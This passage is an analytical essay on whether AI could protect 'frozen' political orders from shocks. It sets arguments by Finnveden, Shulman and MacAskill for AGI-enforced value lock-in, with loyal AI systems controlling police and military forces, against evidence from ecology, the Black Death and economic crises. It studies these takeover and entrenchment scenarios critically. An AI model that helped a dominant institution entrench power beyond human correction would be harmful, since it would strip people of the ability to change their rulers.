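# Environmental shocks and technological change as pressures on frozen institutions

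## Frozen institutions and the claim that AI could shield them from shocks

A frozen order is a political order whose founders designed its central rules or values to resist change from any source. Many rulers have wanted one, but none has kept the central rules fixed for more than a small fraction of the time spans discussed below, partly because the conditions around an institution change. An epidemic may kill a third of the workforce, the rains may fail for a decade, a banking system may collapse, or someone may invent the printing press. A "shock" here means any such change in conditions, sudden or slow, that the makers of the existing rules did not have in mind.

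Since about 2022, a few writers on the long-term future have argued that artificial intelligence could protect frozen institutions from shocks. They claim that an order run by capable and reliably loyal AI systems could survive disasters, foresee most threats and keep the same goals for millions of years. Older work on ecosystems and states suggests instead that a system that never has to change becomes less able to change, and fails badly when it finally must. The case for AI rests mostly on engineering arguments about machines that nobody has built yet, while the older work relies mostly on evidence from pastures, fisheries and governments, which were not designed to last a million years.

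### Institutions, and what counts as changing one

The economist Douglass North (1991), in *Institutions*, defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction." These include formal constraints, like constitutions and property rights, and informal ones, like taboos, customs and codes of conduct. Sociologists and philosophers usually reserve the word for something with more structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, Seumas Miller describes a set of interlocking roles, each with its own tasks and rules, along with a shared culture and sanctions against people who don't comply. A convention such as driving on the left is too simple to qualify on its own. The sense relevant to frozen orders, which is close to Miller's, is a lasting set of rules, offices and enforced expectations, such as a constitution,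 a church or serfdom.

Miller also distinguishes the parts of an institution from the conditions that sustain it. The judges are part of the US Supreme Court, while the public's acceptance of its authority is an outside condition the court could not last without. The character of the people in the roles also shapes an institution, as Churchill's character shaped Britain's wartime government. The AI proposal amounts to filling these roles with machines whose character does not vary and making the public's acceptance unnecessary.

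Institutional change is easy to miss if one looks only for revolutions. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2009) gives the example of the British House of Lords, which took shape in the thirteenth century and was a hereditary chamber by the early nineteenth. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary peers at the turn of the century. Whether the institution changed depends on what one considers its core. Britain still had an unelected second chamber at the end of the twentieth century, but landed families had lost their power to block legislation in stages. Similarly, a claim that an order is frozen is incomplete unless it specifies which rules or values are supposed to stay fixed, because a frozen order could still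 change its tax rates often.

Some institutions barely change for centuries, even without AI to protect them. North looked at exchange in tribal societies, where people treat innovation as a threat to the group's survival, and at the *suq*, a form of bazaar trade that has existed for thousands of years. Traders in the *suq* prosper by knowing more than the people they trade with, so nobody gains much by setting up public price lists or standard weights. Long-distance caravan trade was just as unlikely to evolve from within, and North attributed its eventual disappearance to external forces. This is roughly the historical pattern at issue, in which institutions that cannot change from within last until an outside force disrupts them.

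### Lock-in, AGI and the dominant institution

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case for AI-enabled permanence. They wrote it in 2022, and Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published it in 2023.

Under their definition of lock-in, an important feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and much less afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but still cannot predict things like the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition, and so is the moment when independent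 groups of space settlers have scattered too far for anyone to coordinate them again. The definition is based on what will probably happen, unlike those based on what anyone still has the power to change, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's.

Finnveden and colleagues worry most about the special case of global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors could end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, but Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for anything that lasts millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

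A frozen order is one route to lock-in, but a locked-in society can also keep changing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a society could be locked into a cycle of boom and bust. Shocks matter most for a frozen order, since its purpose is to keep something unchanged.

Finnveden and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI good enough that one could build a system to do every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. They deliberately assume nothing far beyond human ability. They call an institution dominant if it has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of AI agents that stay loyal to its goals, and seeks to survive and keep its power.

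MacAskill describes how such an institution might freeze a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that AGI authority over every military and police robot. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places. As the working AIs learned new things and perhaps drifted, the institution would reload the original to check them, which MacAskill compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means. The constitution could contain almost anything, and the examples in *AGI and Lock-in* include a guarantee of democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, and reverence for a particular religion.

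### What unsettled past states

Finnveden and colleagues answer the obvious objection that every regime so far has changed or fallen. They list what brought down past states, without presenting the list as complete, and argue that each cause could stop being a threat.

The first kind of shock is foreign intervention. It ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Aztec empire had stood for about a century when the Spanish and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without conquering it. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would not face this threat, because it would have no outsiders except any alien civilisations. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse likewise argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that without rival states, and with AI to help entrench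 it, the constitution of a global government might last for an extremely long time.

Ageing and death are another source of change, since successors tend to see things differently. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan judged succession to be by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only four years longer. Both could be right, because a regime can outlive its founder and still abandon what the founder believed. AI systems need not age, and an institution could keep spare copies of them.

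New technology has shifted values as well as power. Farming packed people together and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of internal rebellion: coups that succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and uprisings that defeat a security force that stays loyal. Automated and loyal forces would rule out such coups, and a large enough gap in power between those forces and the rebels would rule out the uprisings too.

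*AGI and Lock-in* treats natural disasters separately from these four, mainly as threats to physical survival, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano that could wipe out every copy of what the institution needs. MacAskill counts environmental shocks among the causes of political change. He writes that disease, floods and droughts have "often upended the existing order", but that with advancing technology "almost any environmental risks could be predicted and managed." Solving the problem of a disaster that destroys every data centre would not stop a drought from turning farmers against their government.

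MacAskill makes his claim about environmental risk in one sentence of a long essay and gives no estimate to support it. The claim rests on a broader expectation that advanced AI will process far more information than people can, model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead. He adds that inventions would eventually stop disrupting society once a civilisation reached technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies exist. His claim that there would be far fewer disruptions relies on superintelligent planning, whereas the argument by Finnveden and colleagues requires only human-level AI.

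### The argument in five steps

Put together, these claims suggest an argument that goes further than either work does alone:

1. Shocks changed past institutions by destroying the resources they ran on, by shifting bargaining power from one group to another, or by exposing rulers as incompetent.
2. An AI-run order could survive physical disaster, because it could keep copies of everything it needs in many places.
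3. It could foresee most shocks early enough to prepare.
4. Technological surprise would come to an end, or the order would contain it.
5. The order could adapt its policies to whatever still happened without altering its core.

So shocks would no longer force institutions to change.

Strength in one step can partly make up for weakness in another. An order that can survive nearly anything does not need very good forecasts, and one that adapts well can tolerate some new inventions. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. An institution that gave up growth, technology and even philosophy would seldom meet a situation its founders had not considered, so it would hardly need the fifth step. It would still face environmental shocks, though, and would have to stop the world from changing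 as well as itself, so it would depend more on the second and third steps.

When an epidemic kills many workers, the survivors can demand more because employers cannot replace them. Steps two to five do not directly address this bargaining power. The assumption of a dominant institution rules it out, because the institution's loyal AI agents already do all the essential work and people could not seriously harm it by refusing to cooperate, even in a general strike. The argument therefore explains how an order with uncontested power might keep that power through a plague, but not how anyone would get it. Robin Hanson, an economist, complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill's 2022 book conflated two very different processes. The five steps concern only the one in which an immortal power takes over the world and prevents deviation from its dictates.

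Finnveden and colleagues say they are "mostly making claims about feasibility as opposed to likelihood." They allow that almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goals its own makers could not later change. They consider the storage of goals and the defence of a dominant institution solid parts of their case. They cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift, so they are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal indefinitely. They put the probability that a society could be kept stable for a trillion years at 20% or more, and think it more likely than not if alien civilisations are set aside. They do not recommend building such institutions in general. They think locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, though some stability might be worth having, for instance to protect basic human rights.

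MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events within present lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects on the future, though he says he is not confident that they will occur. His forecast concerns lasting influence in general, including who settles which stars, and does not claim that a frozen order would withstand every drought.

### The case that suppressed change stores up failure

Critics of rigid control doubt that institutions can keep out disturbances for a very long time and still be able to handle them. They think small shocks reveal weak points and force repairs while those are still easy to make, so suppressing the shocks leaves the weak points in place and hidden.

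C. S. Holling described a well-known ecological version of this idea in the 1980s. According to the US National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996), when managers apply fixed rules to get a constant yield of fish, timber or cattle, the system gradually loses resilience, then breaks down suddenly under disturbances it could once have absorbed. Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Gregory Treverton made a similar argument about states in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015. They judged Syria far more fragile than volatile Lebanon next door, because the ruling Baath Party had replaced lively, disorderly markets with Soviet-style planning and the country had no recent record of recovering from turmoil. They held that the best sign of future stability is moderate volatility in the fairly recent past.

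This is weak evidence about states. Syria was already at war when the essay appeared, and Lebanon's banks and currency collapsed a few years later. Taleb had named Syria in 2007 as a dictatorship whose calm was deceptive, which counts in his favour, but he also named Saudi Arabia, whose monarchy survived the uprisings of 2011. The ecological pattern is better supported, but it concerns managers who apply one fixed rule and do not look for hidden damage. A dominant institution of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe would look for such damage by running its AI systems through simulated crises, and would correct the mistakes it noticed.

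The two sides disagree most clearly about whether simulated problems can substitute for real ones. A simulation contains only the problems that someone thought to include. Finnveden and colleagues partly concede this when they ask how much a dominant institution would have to control. They are most uncertain there about cybersecurity, because if power were centralised enough, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that it could not cause in a more divided world.

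## Rigid, robust, resilient and brittle: four different properties

People on both sides of the dispute over frozen orders use words like "stable" and "resilient" loosely. Even in systems engineering, Woods (2015) found four ideas behind "resilience": rebounding from trauma, robustness, the opposite of brittleness, and a lasting ability to adapt. For institutions, four properties need separate names:

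- **Rigidity** is how little an institution's rules change under a given pressure.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep working through a shock without changing.
- **Resilience** is the size of the shock a system can take and still recover its main functions.
- **Brittleness** is the tendency to show little strain up to a threshold and then fail all at once.

Rigidity concerns only the rules, so a rigid institution may work well or badly. In *Institutional dynamics*, the political scientist Oran Young (2009) gives examples from fisheries. An agreement that is very hard to amend may work well while fish are plentiful, then fail because nobody can cut the quotas in time when stocks crash. Flexible rules can also fail, since an authority that changes its quotas at the least sign of stress cannot guide what fishers do. An institution can also cope with most shocks but not with a particular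 one. Arrangements that had managed fish stocks reasonably well proved inadequate when large trawlers with powerful gear arrived in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Steep valleys and wide valleys

The ecologist C. S. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished how quickly a system returns to equilibrium from how much disturbance it can absorb and still persist. One example was the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada's forests that is rare for decades, then multiplies when a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir, and kills most of the mature fir. There had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. The outbreaks make room for spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise crowd out, and young fir grows back. The forest therefore persists despite enormous fluctuations. The Great Lakes had a steadier environment, and their fisheries gave high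 catches for a long time. Then sturgeon, herring and whitefish stocks collapsed and did not recover even after fishing eased.

Holling (1996) named the two properties in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is how well a system near an equilibrium resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to that equilibrium. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it moves into a different state.

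The usual picture is a ball in a valley. The ball is the system's present condition, the ridge is the threshold, and the next valley is a different state, such as shrubland instead of grass. The ball rolls back faster if the sides are steeper, and it can be pushed farther without crossing the ridge if the valley is wider. In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (2004), Walker, Holling and colleagues call the valley's width "latitude" and the ball's closeness to the ridge "precariousness".

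A valley's steepness and width are independent. Suppose a ball at distance *x* from the valley floor rolls back at speed *kx*, and the ridge is at distance *w*. After a sudden push of size *s*, smaller than *w*, the distance left at time *t* is *s*·e^(−*kt*). In a steep, narrow valley with *k* = 2 and *w* = 1, only 14% of the push remains after one unit of time, but a push of 1.1 sends the ball over the ridge. In a gentle, wide valley with *k* = 0.2 and *w* = 5, 82% remains after the same time, but a push of 4 does not send the ball over. Anyone who had seen only small pushes would think the narrow valley much safer.

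The ranking reverses if the pressure is steady. A constant force *F* moves the ball to a distance of *F*/*k*, so the ball crosses the ridge once *F* exceeds *kw*. That limit is 2 in the steep valley and 1 in the gentle one. An order could therefore survive a sudden epidemic and give way under a slowly drying climate, or the reverse.

The valley can also change shape while the ball sits still, so that a smaller push sends the ball over the ridge. Holling's example is grassland in eastern and southern Africa, where wild herds used to graze in short, intense bursts. This kept deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses growing alongside more productive ones that drought kills easily. Ranchers then stocked cattle at a constant, moderate level. The productive grasses took over and yields rose, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the land to shrub.

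### Ten shocks

Two hypothetical orders meet the same ten shocks. The amending order changes one rule after each shock, which fully relieves the pressure. The unbending order changes nothing, carries the unmet pressure forward, and fails when the total passes 17. The last column of the table adds a third order, which also changes nothing but loses half its stored pressure before each new shock.

| Shock | Size | Rules changed so far by the amending order | Pressure in the unbending order | Pressure in the unbending order that drains |
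|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 18 (fails) | 3.0 |

After nine shocks, the amending order has rewritten nine rules and the unbending order none, so the unbending order looks more stable. The tenth shock destroys the unbending order, although it had already survived three shocks of the same size. Young describes the same puzzle in real institutions, some of which outlast their usefulness by years and then collapse after a seemingly small trigger.

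The order that drains pressure has an identical public record for those nine shocks, with no amendments and no breakdowns, and is in no danger. A calm record is therefore not enough to distinguish robustness from brittleness. The example doesn't show how often real institutions store pressure, because it assumes that one order does. It also favors the amending order by assuming that all of its reforms work.

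*Learning from history* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) found that prolonged low stock market volatility predicted banking crises, while the level of volatility did not. The data covered 60 countries and went back as far as 211 years. In quiet periods people take more risk, so credit and debt build up. This is much better evidence than a comparison of two or three countries, but it is about banks, and separate evidence would be needed to show that a long constitutional calm encourages a similar build-up of risk.

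### When rigidity does no harm

An unbending order can last forever if enough pressure dissipates between shocks. If a fraction *r* of the pressure carries over to the next shock and no shock is larger than *s*, the pressure can never exceed *s*/(1 − *r*). In the example, the largest shock is 3 and the threshold is 17. The ceiling is 6 if half the pressure carries over and 15 if four-fifths does, so the order survives in both cases. If nine-tenths carries over, the ceiling is 30, and when the same ten shocks keep repeating, dissipation only delays the failure until the twenty-seventh shock. The difference between losing a fifth of the pressure each time and losing a tenth matters greatly for an order meant to last millions of years, but it would be hard to see in the first twenty-six shocks.

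Fixed rules can provide an outlet for discontent. *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience* (Walker, Gunderson and colleagues, 2006) describes a democratic election as a "programmed instability" that reorganises power without destroying resources. An unamendable constitution that requires regular elections is rigid but may still relieve a lot of discontent, whereas one that permanently requires reverence for a particular religion has no such built-in outlet.

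Rigidity is also harmless if the threshold lies beyond any shock that will ever come. Finnveden and colleagues claim roughly this about a dominant institution, since citizens could not overpower its loyal machines however angry they became. The claim holds only if future shocks are limited in size and the threshold stays where it is, and the African grasslands show that a threshold can move without anyone noticing.

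Young argues that institutions tend to become more brittle with age and that stress overwhelms them sooner or later. He also accepts that some face little stress and that others last indefinitely with no tendency to collapse. If so, rigidity often, but not always, makes institutions brittle.

Warm-blooded animals are a natural example of tight control that lasts. Holling compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive: about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for birds and mammals. Tight regulation narrowed the range and takes ten times the energy, yet birds and mammals flourish. Walker, Holling and colleagues attribute this to a hundred million years of natural selection, which produced strong feedbacks that keep the body away from the nearby lethal limit. The controls on fisheries and farms have no such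 history, and neither would those of a newly built AI-run order.

### What an observer would have to measure

The record of past rule changes is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it does not show how much pressure the order has stored, how fast that pressure drains, where the threshold is, whether the threshold is moving, or how large the coming shocks will be.

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, proposes measuring "saturation", how much of a system's capacity to respond is already in use. After the ninth shock, the unbending order is at 17 out of 17, and the one that drains is at about 4. In a real organisation, saturation is hard to measure from outside. Woods finds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, partly because staff fill the gaps themselves. Some operators of critical digital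 infrastructure therefore accept small failures, even at important times, to learn more about where the limits are.

Researchers have also studied slower recovery from small disturbances, known as critical slowing down, as a warning sign that requires no knowledge of the threshold. Steepness and width are independent in general, but near one common type of tipping point they shrink together, so a slower return can indicate that the ridge is closer. The simplest equation for this type is d*x*/d*t* = *m* − *x*², where *m* stands for outside conditions. The valley floor is at √*m* and the ridge at −√*m*, so they are 2√*m* apart, and the rate of return near the floor is also 2√*m*. As *m* falls from 1 to 0.01, both drop to a tenth of their starting value, and when *m* reaches zero the valley disappears.

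Slower recovery shows up in ordinary fluctuations. Each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation), and the effects of random disturbances accumulate (higher variance). If a fraction *a* of each deviation remains at the next measurement, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²), so the variance roughly quadruples as *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 papers that had looked for warning signs of this and other kinds in real data. About 68% reported success, 3% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. These percentages are weak evidence of how often the signs would work in advance, because most of the studies examined tipping points that researchers already knew had happened, and journals prefer positive results.

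A test on honey bees is more informative because it included colonies that survived. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, used temperature records from ten Italian hives. Five were infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before collapse, but they also rose in healthy hives. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination, the two signs scored between 0.32 and 0.53. A simple fall in average temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but in the team's simulations a year of data was never enough for a lasting, statistically significant signal. Even in a 27-year record, such a signal took more than four years to appear.

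The usual early warning signals can also appear when no tipping point is near, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026). *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with many interacting variables, the signals may emerge only very close to the threshold. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that indicators tuned to past events can give false alarms or miss future events. It also finds cases where one system gives warning but a second system that depends on it does not.

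The method has two further problems when applied to institutions. A sudden shock can push the ball over the ridge from a healthy position, so there is no slowing to detect beforehand. The method also needs something that fluctuates, and a government that suppresses protest removes much of that evidence. The few protests that remain may be as poor a guide to public anger as hive temperature was to the strength of a colony.

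### Regime, rules and society

Whether an order "survived" also depends on whether we mean the regime (the group that holds power), the rules it enforces, or the society (the people who live under both). An election can replace the rulers without changing the rules, and a ruling party can keep power while abandoning its founding doctrine. In southeastern Zimbabwe, a severe drought in the early 1980s led cattle ranchers to remove their livestock and fences and run the land together as wildlife conservancies. In Walker, Holling and colleagues' account, the ranchers gave up their old way of using the land so they could keep making a living there.

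Resilience in this sense is not praise. Walker, Gunderson and colleagues point out that harsh dictatorships can be very resilient.

Young distinguishes adjustments to rules from changes to an arrangement's basic character. An agreement on fish stocks that cross boundaries was added to the law of the sea without making it a different system. Giving coastal states exclusive economic zones was a more basic change, because it altered who controlled the fisheries. The ten amendments in the example could be either kind. If they altered only quotas and taxes, the amending order kept its core, but if they replaced its central values, its founders failed to freeze it, even if the population did well throughout. The founders of an unbending order might call it a success if it kept every rule through a famine that killed half its people.

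## How pandemics and economic crises change institutions

A pandemic or an economic crisis changes what people can demand, what rulers can afford or what both sides expect, but institutions change only if somebody acts on those shifts.

Scarcity is the most studied channel, because it gives the survivors of an epidemic bargaining power. A shock can also take away an institution's money or members. After the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, members of craft guilds had less reason to keep their promises to colleagues who might soon die. Gary Richardson and Michael McBride argue that guilds responded by offering prayers for souls in purgatory, so that a member who cheated the guild risked losing those prayers as well as business. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a review of research on the plague, reports this argument. It also lists a decline in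 the authority of religious institutions among the plague's long-run effects, which is an example of lost legitimacy.

Finally, a shock can help opponents act at the same time. Many people may want to revolt but stay at home because they expect others to do the same. A banking collapse or a lockdown that hits them all in the same week gives them a reason to think others will join a revolt.

A critical juncture is a short period in which a shock widens the range of possible institutions and small differences have lasting effects. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson use the Black Death as their main example. The term is easy to misuse because people usually apply it after they know that outcomes diverged. It helps explain the divergence only if the places being compared differed beforehand in ways that can be checked.

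### Why a temporary crisis can produce permanent rights

Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) tries to explain why a temporary crisis can cause permanent change. In their model, a rich elite governs and sets taxes, while the poor majority cannot vote but can revolt. A revolt destroys part of that year's income, so it costs least in a recession, when there is less income to lose. The elite can offer money to prevent a revolt, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the economy recovers and revolt becomes too expensive again. Extending the vote to the poor solves this problem, because they can then set taxes in both good and bad years.

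*Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture notes by Acemoglu (2026), contains a simpler version in which the threat of revolt comes and goes because the poor can only sometimes organise. Let *θ* be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and *µ* the share of the economy that a revolt would permanently destroy. The poor get 1 − *θ* if they do nothing and 1 − *µ* if they revolt, so they have a reason to revolt only if *θ* is greater than *µ*.

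Now let *q* be the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, *β* the weight people put on next year relative to this one, and *G* the extra share of income the poor would get from the taxes they like best. If the elite pays only when it faces a threat, the poor can expect an average share of

1 − *θ* + (1 − *β*(1 − *q*))·*G*.

With the vote, they get 1 − *θ* + *G*.

Suppose the elite take 60% of income, a revolt would destroy 45% of the economy, *G* is 20% and *β* is 0.9. The poor get 40% by doing nothing, 55% by revolting and 60% with the vote. If the poor can organise only one year in ten, the elite's payments raise the poor's share to about 44%, so the poor would rather revolt, and only the vote will stop them. If they can organise eight years in ten, the payments raise their share to 56%, which is enough to keep the elite in power. A rare threat can therefore force a lasting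 reform that a nearly constant one would not. The elite can promise somewhat more if they expect a broken promise to bring revolt at the next opportunity, but Acemoglu shows that there is still a limit to what they can promise.

All of this assumes that repression does not work or costs too much. The elite pays for repression only in the years when it faces a threat, whereas it pays democratic taxes every year. In the example, the vote costs the rich at least 20% of national income. Averaged the same way, repression costs them about 11%, even if it takes their entire income in every threatened year, so they would repress if they could. Rare crises therefore make promises less believable but repression more affordable, and the model gives no general reason to expect reform.

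Crises can also undo reform, because the rich have less to lose from a coup during a recession. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, then lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Formal rights do not always change who holds real power. Acemoglu's example is the US South, where the repression of Black workers persisted after emancipation and enfranchisement.

Most extensions of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America came amid social unrest, which fits the model. Other explanations also fit some of these cases, for instance that elites wanted a better-educated workforce or were tired of paying for political favours. Acemoglu says that some evidence is consistent with the theory "but much remains to be done."

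### The Black Death in England, eastern Europe and Egypt

The plague is a good test of the scarcity channel because it killed people and left land, buildings and animals untouched. Its severity also varied widely by chance. The death rate averaged about 40% across 274 places, but Trento lost 80% of its people while nearby Verona lost 45%.

In 1300 around half the English population were serfs, bound to a lord and owing him labour or fines. Jedwab and colleagues put their number at 2 million before the plague, about 1 million in 1400 and only a few thousand by 1500. Landlords resisted the decline at first. The Statute of Labourers was meant to hold wages down, and lords as a group would have gained if everyone had obeyed it. But each lord with empty fields did better by hiring at the going rate, and workers were willing to risk a small fine for a much better contract. Mark Bailey's study of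 28 manors found that serfdom declined mainly because serfs left, and much less because lords freed them or peasants resisted.

English serfs could gain rights if they had somewhere else to go and landlords competed for them. This mechanism differs from the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where people have to frighten the elite into granting rights.

Lords in eastern Europe imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500, and it lasted until the nineteenth century. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain the contrast with the west by workers' alternatives. When labour is scarce, lords gain more from coercing workers, but workers also have better options elsewhere, and eastern Europe had fewer and weaker cities to escape to. Margaret Peters emphasises the role of rulers. Western kings increasingly paid for armies with taxes and loans, while weaker rulers needed nobles to fight for them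 and let the nobles have their serfs in return. Western demand for eastern grain may also have made forced labour more profitable.

The common description of the Black Death as the same shock with opposite results in western and eastern Europe is only roughly right. Central and eastern cities seem to have had lower mortality than western ones, though nobody has reliable estimates for most of eastern Europe. The second serfdom also came a century and a half after the plague, which left plenty of time for other causes.

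In *How history's deadliest pandemic shaped politics in Central Europe for centuries*, written for general readers, the political scientists Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler present their research on the plague. They think the size of the shock was decisive, because lords could stop each other from poaching workers only where the death toll was low enough. To test this, they scored each German electoral district on the severity and closeness of recorded outbreaks, then compared the scores with much later outcomes. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with more equal landholding, a Conservative Party vote 10.6 to 14.1 percentage points lower in 1871, and a Nazi vote 3.4 to 8.8 points lower in July 1932.

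A correlation across more than five centuries needs some evidence from the years in between. Gingerich and Vogler found that towns hit harder by the plague were more likely to introduce local elections between 1300 and 1500, although this result weakened once they added controls. Large estates were also less common in the harder-hit parts of Prussia in 1816. But the lightly hit districts were mostly in the east, which was already different. Bosshart and Dittmar (2022), in *Pandemic Shock and Economic Divergence*, describe it as a region of colonial settlement with powerful lords, unlike the politically fragmented west. Eastern and western German cities had developed similarly before the plague. Afterwards, they found, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to earlier trends and the western path, and self-government advanced only in the west. Gingerich and Vogler's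 results held up under many statistical checks, including ones for location, but it remains hard to separate the effects of a milder plague from those of stronger lords.

Of the cases in this history, Egypt comes closest to a rigid institution meeting a huge shock. Its total output before the plague was roughly equal to England's. In *Thirty Years after Lopez, Miskimin, and Udovitch*, Borsch (2004) argues that the landholding system of the Mamluks, the military elite who ruled Egypt, let landlords hold together and refuse to lower rents, which English lords could not do. The Mamluks' holdings were scattered, changed hands often and did not pass to their heirs, and a bureaucracy stood between them and the villages. An individual landlord therefore had little reason to offer better terms to save a particular estate.

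After the Black Death, Egypt's landholders prevailed in bargaining with the peasants, but their agricultural revenue fell from about 9 million dinars to little more than 1 million over a century and a half as peasants fled to the cities and the irrigation system decayed. Grain prices rose in Egypt and wages seem to have fallen, while in England grain got cheaper and wages rose.

Landholding may not be the only cause. Egyptian farming depended on canals and dykes that needed a fairly fixed amount of upkeep however many people were left, whereas English farmers relied on rain and could abandon poor land. More flexible landlords might have kept more peasants but still lost some of the canals. A comparison of two countries cannot show how much each factor contributed. The Mamluks stayed in power until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, so the rules, though ruinous, did not bring down the regime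 quickly.

The plague also strengthened some rulers. Survivors had more income above subsistence, which governments could tax to build armies and absorb their neighbours. Jedwab and colleagues divided western Europe into squares 400 kilometres wide and found that a 10% increase in plague mortality was associated with 2.5 fewer sovereign states in a square by 1700. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a shock can also concentrate power.

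### Economic crises and the fall of regimes

Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, found that studies were almost evenly divided on whether economic crises destabilise regimes in general, although many political scientists have treated the link as settled. The Weimar Republic fell in 1933 during a depression, and Chile's government fell to a coup in 1973 during an economic crisis. But Mobutu Sese Seko stayed in power in Congo through a recession from 1975 to 1983, and Augusto Pinochet survived Chile's recession of 1982–1983.

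His five papers break the process into steps. A crisis causes hardship, people blame the regime, some of them challenge it through protests or a coup, and the regime either resists or falls. Any of these steps may not happen. Long slumps and high inflation had the strongest effects, while sudden shocks and banking, currency and debt crises had weaker ones.

Elections can be an outlet for discontent in ordinary times. But Krishnarajan found that national elections held during crises in western Europe since 1976 produced a lasting rise in dissatisfaction with the regime, and that competitive elections held during crises worldwide since 1945 raised the risk of coup attempts. Regular elections under an unamendable constitution might therefore work badly as an outlet for discontent when pressure on the institutions is highest.

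Democracies with competent bureaucracies were less likely to collapse in a crisis, according to data since 1903, apparently because the bureaucracies reduced the hardship. In data on autocracies since 1875, rulers with income from natural resources were safer. That income continued during crises, paid for repression and helped them borrow abroad.

Krishnarajan compared each country with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between countries. He also used the state of the world economy to isolate downturns that a regime had not caused. This is better than correlating growth with coups, but still imperfect, because a global slump can also weaken a regime's foreign patrons or topple a neighboring government, and either could endanger a ruler whose own economy was doing fine.

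### COVID-19 and the end of zero-COVID

COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of people than the Black Death, as Gingerich and Vogler point out, and many of the dead were past working age. It therefore did not make labour scarce on anything like the same scale. If it changed institutions, it had to do so mainly through emergency powers, protest and changes in trust.

COVID-19 at first raised trust in government in some places. Damien Bol and colleagues found that western Europeans surveyed just after their country's first lockdown began trusted their government more than those surveyed just before. The long-run effect may be the opposite. Cevat Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka found that people exposed to earlier epidemics between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in political leaders and institutions long afterwards. It will take years to learn whether people who were that age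 during COVID-19 follow the same pattern.

Emergency powers could outlast the emergency. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. When the pandemic powers were about to expire in 2022, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of emergency. The government then declared one because of the war in Ukraine.

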